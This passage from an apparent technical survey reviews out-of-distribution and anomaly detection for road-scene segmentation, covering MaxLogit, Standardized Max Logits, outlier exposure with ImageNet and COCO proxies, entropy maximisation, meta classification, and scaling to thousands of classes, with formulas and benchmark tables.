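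A partial hand-off is still plausible, since it would explain why MaxLogit did somewhat better than softmax confidence in the original maps. But MaxLogit doesn't remove the border problem.

### Logits of different sizes

A more serious weakness is that the typical size of the largest logit depends on the class. Jung and colleagues plotted its distribution for each predicted class and found that unknown objects labelled *road* could have higher logits than real trains labelled *train*. A single threshold for all classes therefore misses those unknown objects or flags the trains as unknown.

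Standardized Max Logits (SML), their remedy, compares each logit with what is normal for its class. It has four steps, and none of them changes the network:

1. The network processes the training images. For each class $c$, SML takes all pixels that the network labels $c$ and computes the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of their largest logits. This uses the predicted labels, so it needs no annotations.
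2. For each pixel of a new image, with largest logit $L$ and predicted class $\hat y$, SML computes
$$S=\frac{L-\mu_{\hat y}}{\sigma_{\hat y}}.$$
3. Boundary suppression replaces the values near borders between predicted classes with averages of neighbouring values farther from the border. It begins with pixels up to 8 pixels from a border and works inwards in four rounds.
4. Dilated smoothing averages each value with others around it, using a 7 × 7 grid of points spaced 6 pixels apart and giving nearer points more weight.

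The anomaly score is the negative of the standardized logit. Suppose the largest logits average 12 for road, with a standard deviation of 2, and 6 for train, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A crate labelled *road* has a logit of 8, and a real train has a logit of 6. MaxLogit scores them −8 and −6, so the train looks more anomalous. Standardizing changes the crate's logit to (8 − 12)/2 = −2 and the train's to (6 − 6)/1.5 = 0. Their anomaly scores are then 2 and 0, so the crate looks more anomalous.

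Jung and colleagues measured the effect of each step on the 100 validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, using DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet-101 encoder.

| Score | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 18.77 | 38.13 |
| Standardized | 27.61 | 15.46 |
| Standardized, with boundary suppression | 31.63 | 14.58 |
| Standardized, with smoothing | 36.00 | 15.65 |
| All steps | 36.55 | 14.53 |

Standardization accounts for nearly all of the fall in FPR95, so differences between classes caused far more false alarms at that threshold than borders did. Smoothing contributes most of the remaining gain in AP. Applying boundary suppression and smoothing to plain MaxLogit lowered AP by 1.45 points and raised FPR95 by 2.60. Jung and colleagues explain that averaging neighbouring values makes little sense when the same logit value means different things for different classes.

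SML reached an AP of 31.1 on the hidden test images of the same dataset. Nearest neighbours, the best earlier method on the leaderboard that needed neither outliers nor additional training, reached 3.6. SML also improved on MaxLogit with three smaller encoders. The full procedure raised the processing time from 61 to 75 milliseconds per image.

Jung and colleagues also measured how much false alarms from each score would degrade the segmentation of ordinary street scenes. They set each score's threshold to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels in Fishyscapes Lost and Found, applied it to the Cityscapes validation images, and counted every flagged pixel of a known class as a segmentation error. The mIoU fell from 80.3% to 19.2% with softmax confidence, 26.2% with MaxLogit and 68.7% with SML. Plain MaxLogit would therefore make the segmentation of known classes almost useless at that recall.

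Jung and colleagues warn that SML's smoothing may erase very small obstacles. For an object no more than 6 pixels across, only the central point of the smoothing grid falls on the object. That point has about 16% of the total weight, and the rest comes from the surrounding road. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023) adds that boundary suppression and smoothing need tuning for each dataset.

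The class averages come from the training images, so they may also be invalid in different scenery. On RoadAnomaly, SML lowered FPR95 from 64.9% to 49.7% but raised AP only from 24.4 to 25.8. Galesso and colleagues got an FPR95 of 39.0% there using plain MaxLogit and the same kind of network, trained on the more varied BDD100K images instead of Cityscapes. Varied training data may therefore help more than correcting the logits afterwards. *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation* (2023) tried another correction, subtracting the smallest logit. This reduced false alarms on Fishyscapes but not on RoadAnomaly, where the scenes differ more from the training images.

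### MaxLogit on newer networks

Shoeb and colleagues also tested MaxLogit on their DINOv2 network, which has an mIoU of 83% on Cityscapes.

| Score | Obstacle track AP | Obstacle track FPR95 | Obstacle track F1 | Lost and Found AP | Lost and Found FPR95 | Lost and Found F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 42.73 | 4.26 | 21.89 | 60.19 | 12.88 | 41.32 |
| Softmax entropy | 42.73 | 4.27 | 15.04 | 36.87 | 14.86 | 30.37 |

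The two obstacle-track APs are identical to the second decimal, and one may be a copying error, though the survey gives no way to tell which. The two scores could tie by chance, and their FPR95 values are also almost equal, but their F1 scores on the same images differ by almost seven points. The 42.7 quoted earlier for entropy on this network is therefore uncertain as well. The Lost and Found results are better evidence, with MaxLogit leading by 23 points of AP and 11 points of F1.

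Shoeb and colleagues conclude that MaxLogit does much better than softmax confidence, but they list no softmax confidence result for the DINOv2 network. Their softmax score of 15.72 on the obstacle track comes from an older network, so the gap between it and MaxLogit's 42.73 includes any improvement from the better encoder.

Researchers still use MaxLogit as a baseline, and *DriveOSS* applies it to LiDAR points. Others use it as part of a larger method. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) groups pixels with similar features into clusters, then classifies each cluster by the share of its pixels whose largest logit is below a threshold. A few uncertain pixels therefore have less effect than they would if each pixel were classified separately. On its own, even with DINOv2, MaxLogit reaches only about half the obstacle-track AP that maximised entropy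 achieved in 2021 by training on outliers.

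## Does training on objects from other datasets help?

Maximised entropy and MaxLogit differ mainly in training. For maximised entropy, the network is also trained on objects that fit none of its classes. These proxy outliers come from other datasets and represent the unknown objects a car might encounter. This training, called outlier exposure, is harder to apply to pixels than to whole images, because a street scene can contain known and unknown objects side by side and the network has to learn the boundary between them. General photo collections also contain many cars, people and roads, which the network should not learn to flag as anomalies.

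### ImageNet images as outliers

Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection for semantic segmentation*, trained a separate network to tell street scenes from everything else. For "everything else", they used ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and labelled every ImageNet pixel as an outlier. Some of these labels are wrong, because ImageNet also contains cars and people, which are normal in street scenes. To limit the effect of the wrong labels, the team trained on equal numbers of street and ImageNet images. Cars appear in about 1 in 100 ImageNet images but in almost every street image, so the network still learned that a car is usually normal.

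Training on other datasets worked well for detecting whole unfamiliar images. On WildDash, with five altered street scenes left out, the network reached an AP of 89.2, while softmax confidence reached at most 17.6. But the same network was worse than softmax confidence at finding large animals pasted into street images, with an AP of 13.1 compared to 28.8. None of its training images contained a border between familiar and unfamiliar content.

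The team therefore cut objects out of ImageNet images along their bounding boxes, shrank them to 5% of the street image and pasted them in at random positions. Training on these images raised the AP on large pasted animals to 87.9. AP also rose from 2.4 to 25.6 on eight real street photographs with animals, compared with 6 to 7 for softmax confidence.

A follow-up paper, *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift* (Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues, 2019), measured the effect of pasting separately. Pasting during training raised the AP on WildDash scenes with pasted animals from 2.9 to 46.0. Using only the inside of each ImageNet bounding box, instead of the full photograph, barely changed the AP but raised the mIoU on WildDash from 43.7% to 47.2%. The team attributes this gain to leaving out ImageNet backgrounds, which contain a lot of sky, vegetation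 and road that the network would otherwise have to treat as both normal and anomalous.

The 2019 study also compared four ways to train on outliers:

- An extra class gives the network one more output, which is the correct label for every outlier.
- Yes-or-no outputs replace the softmax with an independent decision for each known class, and "no" is correct for all of them on an outlier.
- A uniform softmax gives all known classes the same probability on an outlier, as in the original outlier exposure.
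- A separate head estimates the probability that a pixel is an outlier, while the head that assigns classes never trains on outliers.

| Training on outliers | AP on pasted animals | mIoU on WildDash |
|---|---|---|
| None (softmax confidence) | 6.0 | 49.1 |
| Extra class | 33.6 | 45.6 |
| Uniform softmax | 41.7 | 46.7 |
| Separate head | 46.8 | 47.4 |
| Yes-or-no outputs | 57.3 | 42.7 |

All four versions detected the animals far better than the untrained baseline but segmented the known classes somewhat worse. The version with yes-or-no outputs had the highest AP and segmented the known classes worst. Bevandić and colleagues preferred the separate head to the uniform softmax partly because it raised fewer false alarms at borders between known classes.

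*Dense open-set recognition based on training with noisy negative images* (Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues, 2021) reports its best results with pasted patches whose size varied at random from 0.1% to 10% of the street image. The method was strongest on large outliers. For the small obstacles in Fishyscapes Lost and Found, the best result came from combining the method with softmax confidence.

### Void regions as outliers

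In 2019, Blum and colleagues used another source of outliers, the void regions of Cityscapes. They avoided Pascal VOC because their test objects came from it. One of their networks learned void as an extra class, and another learned to give void pixels a high softmax entropy.

Softmax entropy without training on outliers had an AP of 2.9 on real obstacles and 15.4 on the pasted objects in Fishyscapes Static. The extra class raised these to 10.3 and 45.0, but lowered mIoU on Cityscapes from 80.3% to 70.4%. Entropy training lowered mIoU by only 1.3 points and raised AP to 27.5 on the pasted objects, but AP on the real ones fell to 1.7.

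Training on the void class did less well in later tests. In Chan and colleagues' SegmentMeIfYouCan results, it gave an AP of 36.8 on RoadAnomaly21, ahead of softmax confidence. But it scored below softmax confidence on RoadObstacle21, with 9.2, and far below it on the cleaned Lost and Found images, with 4.4. Void regions come from the same streets and the same camera as the rest of Cityscapes, so a network can learn what they look like without learning much about lost cargo.

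### Maximising entropy on COCO images

COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects, offers much more variety. *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2020) used it to retrain a finished segmentation network. Chan and Rottmann later helped create SegmentMeIfYouCan, the benchmark on which their method did very well.

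Let $p_j$ be the softmax probability of class $j$ at a pixel, and $q$ the number of classes. The training minimises

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\left[\ell_{\text{out}}(x')\right],\qquad \ell_{\text{out}}=-\frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\log p_j.$$

The first term rewards correct labels on street scenes. The outlier term is the cross-entropy with the uniform distribution that Hendrycks and colleagues used for whole images, computed here for each pixel.

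Jensen's inequality shows where the outlier term is smallest. The function $-\log$ is convex, so the average of $-\log p_j$ over the classes is at least $-\log$ of the average probability. The probabilities sum to one, so their average is $1/q$, and

$$\ell_{\text{out}}\;\geq\;-\log\left(\frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}p_j\right)=\log q.$$

The two sides are equal only when every class has the same probability. The softmax entropy reaches its maximum, also $\log q$, at exactly this point, so minimising the loss leads to maximum entropy. With 19 classes, the smallest possible loss is log 19, or 2.94. If one class has 99% and the other 18 share the remaining 1%, the loss is

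$$\frac{-\log 0.99-18\log(0.01/18)}{19}\approx 7.10.$$

Maximising the entropy directly would have the same optimum but would correct confident mistakes, such as labelling a suitcase *car*, more slowly, because its slope is much smaller there. The slope of $\ell_{\text{out}}$ with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k-1/q$, which is about 0.94 for the class with 99% probability. The slope of the entropy with respect to the same logit is only about 0.07 in size.

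The recipe has four steps:

1. Start with DeepLabv3+, a segmentation network already trained on Cityscapes.
2. Remove every COCO image that contains an object of a Cityscapes class or measures less than 480 pixels on either side. This leaves 46,751 images.
3. In each epoch (one pass through the training data), mix 297 of these images, chosen at random, with all 2,975 Cityscapes training images, and train on square crops of 480 pixels.
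4. Stop after 4 epochs, with $\lambda=0.9$, which gives the outlier term nine times the weight of the ordinary one.

Training uses at most 1,188 COCO images, about 2.5% of the pool. They are complete photographs, with nothing pasted into a street scene. The lack of pasting is surprising because the outlier head in the 2019 result was almost useless without it. Pasting may be unnecessary here because the recipe adjusts class outputs that already follow the outlines of objects, whereas a new outlier head can learn to classify the image as a whole.

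The next table compares softmax entropy before and after this training. DualGCN is a weaker segmentation network that the team retrained for 11 epochs with $\lambda=0.25$. All figures are percentages, and the Fishyscapes results come from the 30 public validation images with pasted objects.

| Network | Test | AP before | AP after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | Lost and Found | 46 | 76 | 35 | 9 |
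| DeepLabv3+ | Fishyscapes | 28 | 81 | 18 | 5 |
| DualGCN | Lost and Found | 36 | 51 | 30 | 12 |
| DualGCN | Fishyscapes | 7 | 38 | 46 | 21 |

The mIoU on Cityscapes fell by less than one point from 90.3% for DeepLabv3+, but from 80% to 76% for DualGCN. With DeepLabv3+, the median entropy of obstacle pixels in Lost and Found rose from 0.29 to 0.59 of the maximum, and the median for road pixels stayed close to zero.

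In tests by Chan and colleagues, maximised entropy reached an AP of 85.5 on RoadAnomaly21. The best method that used no outliers, which compares the image with an artificial reconstruction, reached 52.3. Other methods did better on the 100 validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, where maximised entropy had an AP of 44.3 and SynBoost, another reconstruction method, had 64.9. Maximised entropy also had an FPR95 of 37.7% there, compared with 8.7% for Mahalanobis distance, so it missed some of these small obstacles almost completely.

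Shoeb and colleagues repeated the comparison on their DINOv2 network. Training on COCO outliers raised the AP of softmax entropy from 42.7 to 81.5 on the obstacle track and from 36.9 to 85.4 on the cleaned Lost and Found images. Component F1 rose from 15.0 to 38.9 on the former and from 30.4 to 58.8 on the latter. The 42.7 may be a copying error, but the other three gains are proportionally just as large. Because the architecture was the same with and without outliers, much of the advantage comes from the outliers, which still help when the pretrained encoder is strong.

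### Filtering out false alarms

A network trained to produce higher entropy on unknown objects can still produce high entropy on ordinary road, so Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk added a second stage called meta classification, in which a small model predicts whether each flagged patch is a real object.

The procedure divides each pixel's entropy by log 19, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and flags pixels above a threshold $t$. It then computes 83 measurements for each connected patch of flagged pixels, all from the softmax output. They include the mean and variance of the entropy inside the patch, its size and position, the ratio of its interior to its boundary, and the classes that surround it. A logistic regression uses the measurements to estimate the probability that the patch overlaps a real obstacle, and the system discards patches that probably don't.

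The results below are for Lost and Found at $t=0.3$. A flagged patch counts as correct if at least one of its pixels lies on an obstacle.

| Method | False alarms | Missed obstacles | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 7,349 | 218 | 0.28 |
| Original network with filter | 412 | 302 | 0.79 |
| Outlier training | 8,068 | 191 | 0.26 |
| Outlier training with filter | 290 | 308 | 0.82 |

The filter removed 96% of the false alarms after outlier training, but the number of missed obstacles rose by 117. The paper's headline claim is a 52% reduction in errors, from 1,242 to 598, compared with the original network at its best threshold without the filter. Most of that improvement comes from the filter, since adding it to the original network brings the errors down to 714.

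Outlier training helps more at stricter thresholds. At $t=0.7$, the original network with the filter missed 1,512 obstacles, while the retrained one missed 881. Retraining therefore makes the results less sensitive to the choice of threshold.

The filter also had an advantage it would not have in a car, because the team trained it on labelled patches from the Lost and Found test images, holding out one patch at a time for testing. Many of those images are video frames of the same obstacle, so the training patches probably included near copies of the one held out. A filter trained on one set of roads and used on another might discard more real obstacles.

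### Abstention, density and added modules

Later methods kept the proxy outliers but changed what the network learns from them. PEBAL (pixel-wise energy-biased abstention learning) gives the network an extra output for abstaining, which means declining to choose a known class. For a pixel whose correct class is $y$, the abstention part of the loss is

$$-\log\left(p_y+\frac{p_{\text{abstain}}}{a}\right).$$

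Probability assigned to abstention reduces the loss, but less so when $a$ is larger. Suppose the network assigns 30% probability to the correct class and 60% to abstention. The loss is 0.51 with $a=2$ and 1.02 with $a=10$, so a larger $a$ pushes the network more strongly toward choosing a class.

PEBAL uses the energy score to set the abstention penalty $a$ separately for each pixel, with a larger penalty for pixels that look more familiar. Training also lowers the energy of known pixels and raises the energy of pasted COCO objects. The energy then serves as the anomaly score. Shoeb and colleagues describe PEBAL as an improvement on plain MaxLogit, although they list an AP of only 5.0 for it on the obstacle track.

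DenseHybrid combines two estimates that tend to fail in different ways. The network's logits provide an estimate of density, meaning how common such a pixel is among the training data, and an additional output estimates the probability that the pixel is an outlier. The anomaly score is

$$s(x)=\log P(\text{outlier}\mid x)-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp f(x)_k.$$

Training on proxy outliers raises the outlier probability and lowers the density on pasted objects. The outlier probability may be too low for an unknown object that looks nothing like the proxies, but a low density can still raise the anomaly score. A high outlier probability can also raise the score when the density is misleadingly high.

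In the figures reported by Shoeb and colleagues, DenseHybrid has only a slightly higher AP than maximised entropy, with 87.1 against 85.1 on the obstacle track and 78.7 against 77.9 on Lost and Found. The gain in FPR95 is larger, with a drop from 0.75% to 0.24% on the obstacle track and from 9.7% to 2.1% on Lost and Found, so DenseHybrid leaves fewer obstacles with very low scores.

Both methods change the segmentation network, which can reduce its accuracy on known classes. Shoeb and colleagues found in experiments that maximising entropy lowered mIoU by 1.6 points and outlier training with the RbA score lowered it by 2.5. They consider such losses highly undesirable in practice.

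RPL (residual pattern learning) avoids the loss by freezing the segmentation network and adding a small module to it. The module computes a correction, the residual, from the network's internal features, and the system adds it to those features before the final classification. During training, the module learns to leave predictions for known pixels almost unchanged and to make those for pasted outliers uncertain. The car takes its anomaly scores from the corrected features but its label map from the original ones, so the segmentation of known classes does not change.

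UEM, the pixel-level likelihood-ratio method, also keeps its detector outside the segmentation network. It ranks second by AP on the obstacle track, which suggests that freezing the network does not hurt performance much.

### Is the unknown still unknown?

Test objects may no longer be unknown to a detector that has trained on thousands of objects from other datasets. Blum and colleagues argue that if the normal data and the outliers are both public, a high score does not show whether a method recognises anything unfamiliar or has learned to separate those two collections. Shoeb and colleagues add that outlier training changes what entropy means. High entropy may reflect a lack of knowledge before this training, but afterwards it is also the output the network has learned to produce for things resembling the training outliers.

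One worry is that the network might learn to detect the marks left by pasting objects into images. Another is that it might learn "objectness", the general property of being compact and standing out from the background.

In 2018, Bevandić and colleagues pasted familiar objects into street scenes to test whether their network was detecting traces of pasting. In the strictest version, they copied an object to another part of the same image, so the camera and lighting were identical. The network trained on pasted patches flagged the copy with an AP of 19.7, compared with 3.6 for a similar network trained without pasting. They concluded that part of its success on pasted animals came from recognising the pasting.

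It was only a part, though. The same network had an AP of 78.6 on animals pasted without resizing, many of them small. Some of the response to copied objects may also come from their odd positions, such as a car high above the road. The AP of 25.6 on eight photographs of real animals suggests that tests with pasted objects considerably overstate the method's performance, but eight images are too few to say by how much.

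Tests on real photographs avoid this problem, and maximised entropy has a further defence, since its recipe involves no pasting at all.

The worry that the network only learns to detect objects in general is harder to dismiss. The obstacle track evaluates only the road surface and the things on it, so a detector that flagged every object would do very well. Shoeb and colleagues similarly compare the task to separating foreground from background. RoadAnomaly21 is a better test because cars and people count as normal there, so the same detector would raise many false alarms. The AP of 85.5 on RoadAnomaly21 suggests that a network trained with maximised entropy has learned more than objectness, but it may do worse on hazards without a clear outline, such as a flooded stretch of road.

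Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk answer the general objection by noting that their training and test datasets are disjoint, so the network was not trained on any of the test objects. But different images can still show the same classes. COCO has classes for dogs, cows and elephants, and RoadAnomaly21 contains elephants. The 2020 paper acknowledges that some test objects resemble the proxies. The results on Lost and Found support their answer better, because many of the obstacles in that dataset, such as pallets, bumpers and tyres, have no class in COCO, and AP still rose from 46 to 76.

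### Which outliers work best?

Shoeb and colleagues complain that different methods use different outliers and that few studies examine the effect of this choice. The 2020 paper contains one of the clearest comparisons. With the same network and form of loss, the AP on Lost and Found was 46 without outliers, 76 with COCO and 17 with Cityscapes void regions. Training on void regions made the network better at finding other void regions in Cityscapes, but on the new streets of Lost and Found it raised the entropy of many ordinary pixels along with that of the obstacles. The COCO and void runs differed in length and in $\lambda$, but the team had chosen the best settings it found for void.

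A newer approach generates the outliers inside the street scene. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, do this for object detection, where the output is a box around each object instead of a score for each pixel. Their method, SynOE-OD, works as follows:

1. ChatGPT lists objects that would be unusual in a street, which gives a vocabulary of 90 classes.
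2. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, paints one of these objects over a known object or an empty patch of road.
3. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, checks the result. It tightens the box around the new object and shows where the generator painted nothing or merely painted another car.
4. An ordinary detector trains on the edited images, with one extra class for all unknown objects.

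The main training set has 10,702 images with 15,604 generated outliers. The tests in the next two comparisons use photographs of real objects, so editing marks cannot inflate the scores. Without generated outliers, the detector DINO-DETR had an object-level AP of 12.0 on the obstacle images, 2.4 on the RoadAnomaly21 images and 5.2 on Lost and Found. When a quarter of the edited images replaced their originals, these scores rose to 46.4, 26.1 and 29.9. Using all the edited images added only about two more points on the obstacle images and on Lost and Found, and nothing on RoadAnomaly21. The AP for known objects fell from 40.4 to 40.0 with a quarter of the edited images and to 38.7 with all of them.

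Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether the detector merely recognises classes it was trained on. Of the 90 training classes, 20 occur in the test sets. The team removed those 20 and retrained the detector, then did the same with 20 classes that occur in none of the test sets, such as lamps and printers. The table gives object-level AP.

| Detector and test | All 90 classes | Without 20 test classes | Without 20 other classes |
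|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-DETR, obstacle images | 48.7 | 47.2 | 48.3 |
| DINO-DETR, RoadAnomaly21 images | 26.0 | 25.8 | 25.9 |
| DINO-DETR, Lost and Found | 32.0 | 30.5 | 31.5 |
| Grounding DINO, RoadAnomaly21 images | 29.3 | 28.4 | 27.7 |
| Grounding DINO, Lost and Found | 29.2 | 25.6 | 25.1 |

Removing the test classes lowered DINO-DETR's score by at most 1.5 points. For Grounding DINO, removing the unrelated classes lowered the score slightly more than removing the test classes did, so the drop seems to come from having fewer and less varied examples rather than from missing the test classes. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that outlier exposure works only on objects included in training. However, the evidence is from bounding boxes rather than pixel-level segmentation, and both detectors had already been trained on large general datasets, which probably included many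 of the "unknown" objects under other names.

Accurate labels mattered more than the number of outliers or their classes. The generator's output often didn't match its instructions, and in 1,307 cases it replaced a car with another car. Restoring the original cars and their labels raised the AP for cars from 51.0 to 54.7, because the detector no longer learned that some cars are unknown objects. Similarly, the ImageNet backgrounds used in 2019 had trained the network to treat ordinary sky and road as outliers.

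## What happens when tens of known classes become thousands?

The 19 Cityscapes classes mostly look different from one another. A larger set usually includes many lookalike classes that split the probability among them. Hendrycks and colleagues developed MaxLogit to address this problem. Most evidence with a thousand or more classes comes from classifiers that label whole images, often with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K.

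### Ten breeds of dog

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes, and ten of them are near-identical breeds of dog. A photograph of a dog gets a logit of 10 for each of these breeds and 0 for the other 990 classes. A photograph of an unknown object gets a logit of 7 for one class and 0 for the other 999. Their softmax confidences are

$$\frac{e^{10}}{10e^{10}+990}\approx 0.10\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{e^{7}}{e^{7}+999}\approx 0.52.$$

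Softmax confidence therefore ranks the dog as much more anomalous than the unknown object. The dog gets low confidence only because its breed is unclear. MaxLogit scores the dog −10 and the unknown object −7, so it correctly ranks the unknown object as more anomalous.

The problem in this example comes from the similar classes, not the total number of classes. With only 20 classes, including the same ten breeds, the dog's confidence would still be 0.10, but the unknown object's would rise to 0.98, so the gap between them would be wider than with 1,000 classes.

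Hendrycks and colleagues also write that the number of classes does not affect the logits, because they are not normalised. This is true of each logit, but the largest logit tends to be higher when there are more classes. If the logits of an unknown object were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the largest would average about 1.8 with 19 classes and 3.2 with 1,000. MaxLogit could therefore give unknown objects somewhat lower anomaly scores as the number of classes grows.

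Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, measured how quickly softmax confidence gets worse at detecting unknowns as the number of known classes grows. They trained the same type of network on random subsets of ImageNet-1K, with between 50 and 1,000 classes and 700 images per class. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, the share of unknown images also accepted rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000. (Huang and Li call this share FPR95, but the pixel-level FPR95 swaps the roles of known and unknown.) A bigger random subset contains more lookalike classes, which fits the argument about dogs. It also covers more of the visual world, so an unknown object is more likely to resemble a known class, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

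### How much does MaxLogit gain?

Hendrycks and colleagues compared the two scores on increasingly difficult sets of known classes. The figures are average AUROCs in percent.

| Known classes | Number of classes | Softmax confidence | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90.08 | 90.22 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 365 | 76.0 | 85.8 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 85.2 | 87.2 |
| ImageNet-21K, tested on Species | About 22,000 before cleaning | 54.6 | 63.2 |

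MaxLogit makes almost no difference on CIFAR-10, which may explain why earlier work on small datasets overlooked it. But the gain does not simply grow with the number of classes, since it is larger on Places365 than on ImageNet-1K.

The individual ImageNet-1K results for softmax confidence average 83.8, not the printed 85.2, so the gain there is probably about 3.4 points instead of 2. About half of the average improvement on Places365 comes from one test set of computer-generated blob images, where AUROC rose from 72 to 98. On Places69, which contains real scenes from other classes and is the most realistic of the five tests, AUROC rose only from 61 to 64.

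The largest test required new data because older test sets often contain objects that a network trained on ImageNet-21K already knows. For example, more than 1,000 ImageNet-21K classes overlap with CIFAR-10. The team built the Species dataset to avoid this overlap. It has over 700,000 images of more than a thousand species that ImageNet-21K lacks, all from the nature website iNaturalist.

An AUROC of 63.2 on Species is weak, since random guessing would give 50. Softmax confidence was worse than guessing for six of the ten groups of species, including fish and insects. Two other types of network, including a vision transformer, gave nearly the same averages, although earlier papers had credited vision transformers with making the problem almost trivial.

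The paper states that MaxLogit beats softmax confidence on every test set, but its own results include exceptions. For mammals, MaxLogit raised AUROC from 45.0 to 50.0 with a convolutional network, but lowered it from 47.6 to 47.5 with the transformer and from 48.1 to 46.3 with an MLP-Mixer. It also lowered AUROC from 80 to 79 on the blobs with ImageNet-1K.

### New classes or new styles?

Later tests with 1,000 classes suggest that MaxLogit's advantage over softmax confidence depends heavily on the kind of unknown image. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, divides its ImageNet-1K test sets into a harder "near" group and an easier "far" group. Replacing softmax confidence with MaxLogit raised AUROC from 85.2 to 89.6 on the far group, but only from 76.0 to 76.5 on the near group.

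Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, tested new classes and changes in appearance separately. The new classes come from ImageNet-21K and are split into an easy and a hard set. The changed images show ImageNet-1K classes as artworks (ImageNet-R) or with noise, blur or simulated weather (ImageNet-C). The table gives AUROC for the same ResNet-50 network.

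| Test for an ImageNet-1K classifier | Softmax confidence | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|
| New classes, easy | 80.16 | 80.28 |
| New classes, hard | 75.01 | 75.05 |
| Known classes as artworks | 80.53 | 86.71 |
| Known classes with noise, blur or weather | 64.63 | 67.92 |

MaxLogit was almost no better than softmax confidence at detecting new classes. Nearly all of its advantage came from flagging familiar objects in an unfamiliar style, which Chan and colleagues' definition does not count as anomalies. This result fits poorly with the argument about dog breeds, because ImageNet-1K has many similar classes, which should have hurt softmax confidence. One possible reason is that the new classes also resemble known ones and therefore get high logits.

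Wang and colleagues still recommend MaxLogit because they want a detector to respond to both kinds of change. They attribute its strength to the length of the feature vector from which the network computes its logits. Familiar images tend to produce longer vectors and thus larger logits, and MaxLogit uses this difference directly.

Reacting to style can be a drawback in driving. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding restyled and corrupted images of known classes to the normal images in their ImageNet-1K benchmark. For most methods, AUROC on the near group fell by more than 10 points.

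### Images with several labels

Dissimilar classes also compete in a softmax. A photograph may show a person, a dog and a bicycle, and a multi-label classifier should predict all three. Such a network scores each class separately, without a softmax. If a detector applies a softmax to those scores, the three correct classes share the probability and the confidence drops.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with networks trained on Pascal VOC and COCO. The unknown images showed 20 other classes, such as dolphins, rhinos and croissants.

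| Known classes | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, MaxLogit | FPR95, softmax confidence | FPR95, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 74.2 | 90.9 | 82.3 | 35.6 |
| COCO | 70.7 | 90.3 | 81.8 | 40.4 |

These are MaxLogit's largest gains on whole images, although Pascal VOC has only 20 classes and COCO 80. They support the idea that competition between classes harms softmax confidence more than the number of classes does. The result is less informative about segmentation, where each pixel has a single correct label and classes compete mainly at borders.

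### Distances to a thousand class centres

Hendrycks and colleagues could not get Mahalanobis distance to work with 1,000 classes. The score requires the inverse of a covariance matrix, and their matrices were so close to having no inverse that rounding errors produced invalid numbers.

Other teams got the method to run, but it performed poorly. In Huang and Li's tests, its average AUROC was 62.0, compared with 79.3 for softmax confidence, and it took 145 minutes to process 60,000 images, while softmax confidence took 3 minutes. In OpenOOD v1.5, its AUROC on the near group fell from 84.2 with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 to 55.4 with ImageNet-1K.

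Measuring distances can still work at this scale. Mahalanobis++, a later version that first scales all feature vectors to the same length, scored 88.1 on ImageNet-1K, compared with 58.5 for the original version (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*).

### What is left to use as an outlier?

Outliers are easy to collect for a network that knows ten classes, but much harder when the known classes cover most everyday objects. Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, concluded that training on a background class can help if a suitable one exists, but is impractical for large image classification datasets. Huang and Li make the same objection.

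A fair test also requires that the outliers not show the classes used in the test. The first version of OpenOOD did not meet this requirement, and Zhang and colleagues write that the overlap turned the task into ordinary supervised classification. They fixed this in version 1.5 for up to 200 known classes. They provide no outliers for ImageNet-1K because they had difficulty finding images that do not overlap with the test sets and knew of no method that had succeeded with outliers on ImageNet-1K.

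The table gives their AUROCs for softmax confidence without outliers and for outlier exposure.

| Known classes | Near, no outliers | Near, outlier exposure | Far, no outliers | Far, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 94.8 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 88.3 | 77.8 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 | 84.8 | 90.1 | 89.0 |

The benefit of using outliers nearly disappears at 200 known classes. Zhang and colleagues think outliers help mainly when they resemble the unknown test images. The CIFAR outliers are similar to Tiny ImageNet, one of the near test sets, so the number of known classes may not be the only reason for the decline.

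Wang and colleagues tested outlier exposure, which means training with outlier images, at both small and large scale. On CIFAR-10, it raised their average AUROC from 93.4 to 98.6. In their large-scale tests, which cover ImageNet-1K and separate networks for birds, cars and aircraft, it lowered the average from 82.7 to about 79 when the outliers were scene photographs from Places. With outliers from YFCC15M, a collection of web photographs, the individual results average about 74 (the paper prints 71.5). The team found that the outliers in the small tests produced network activations similar to those from the test images, and that the match was weaker for Places and YFCC15M.

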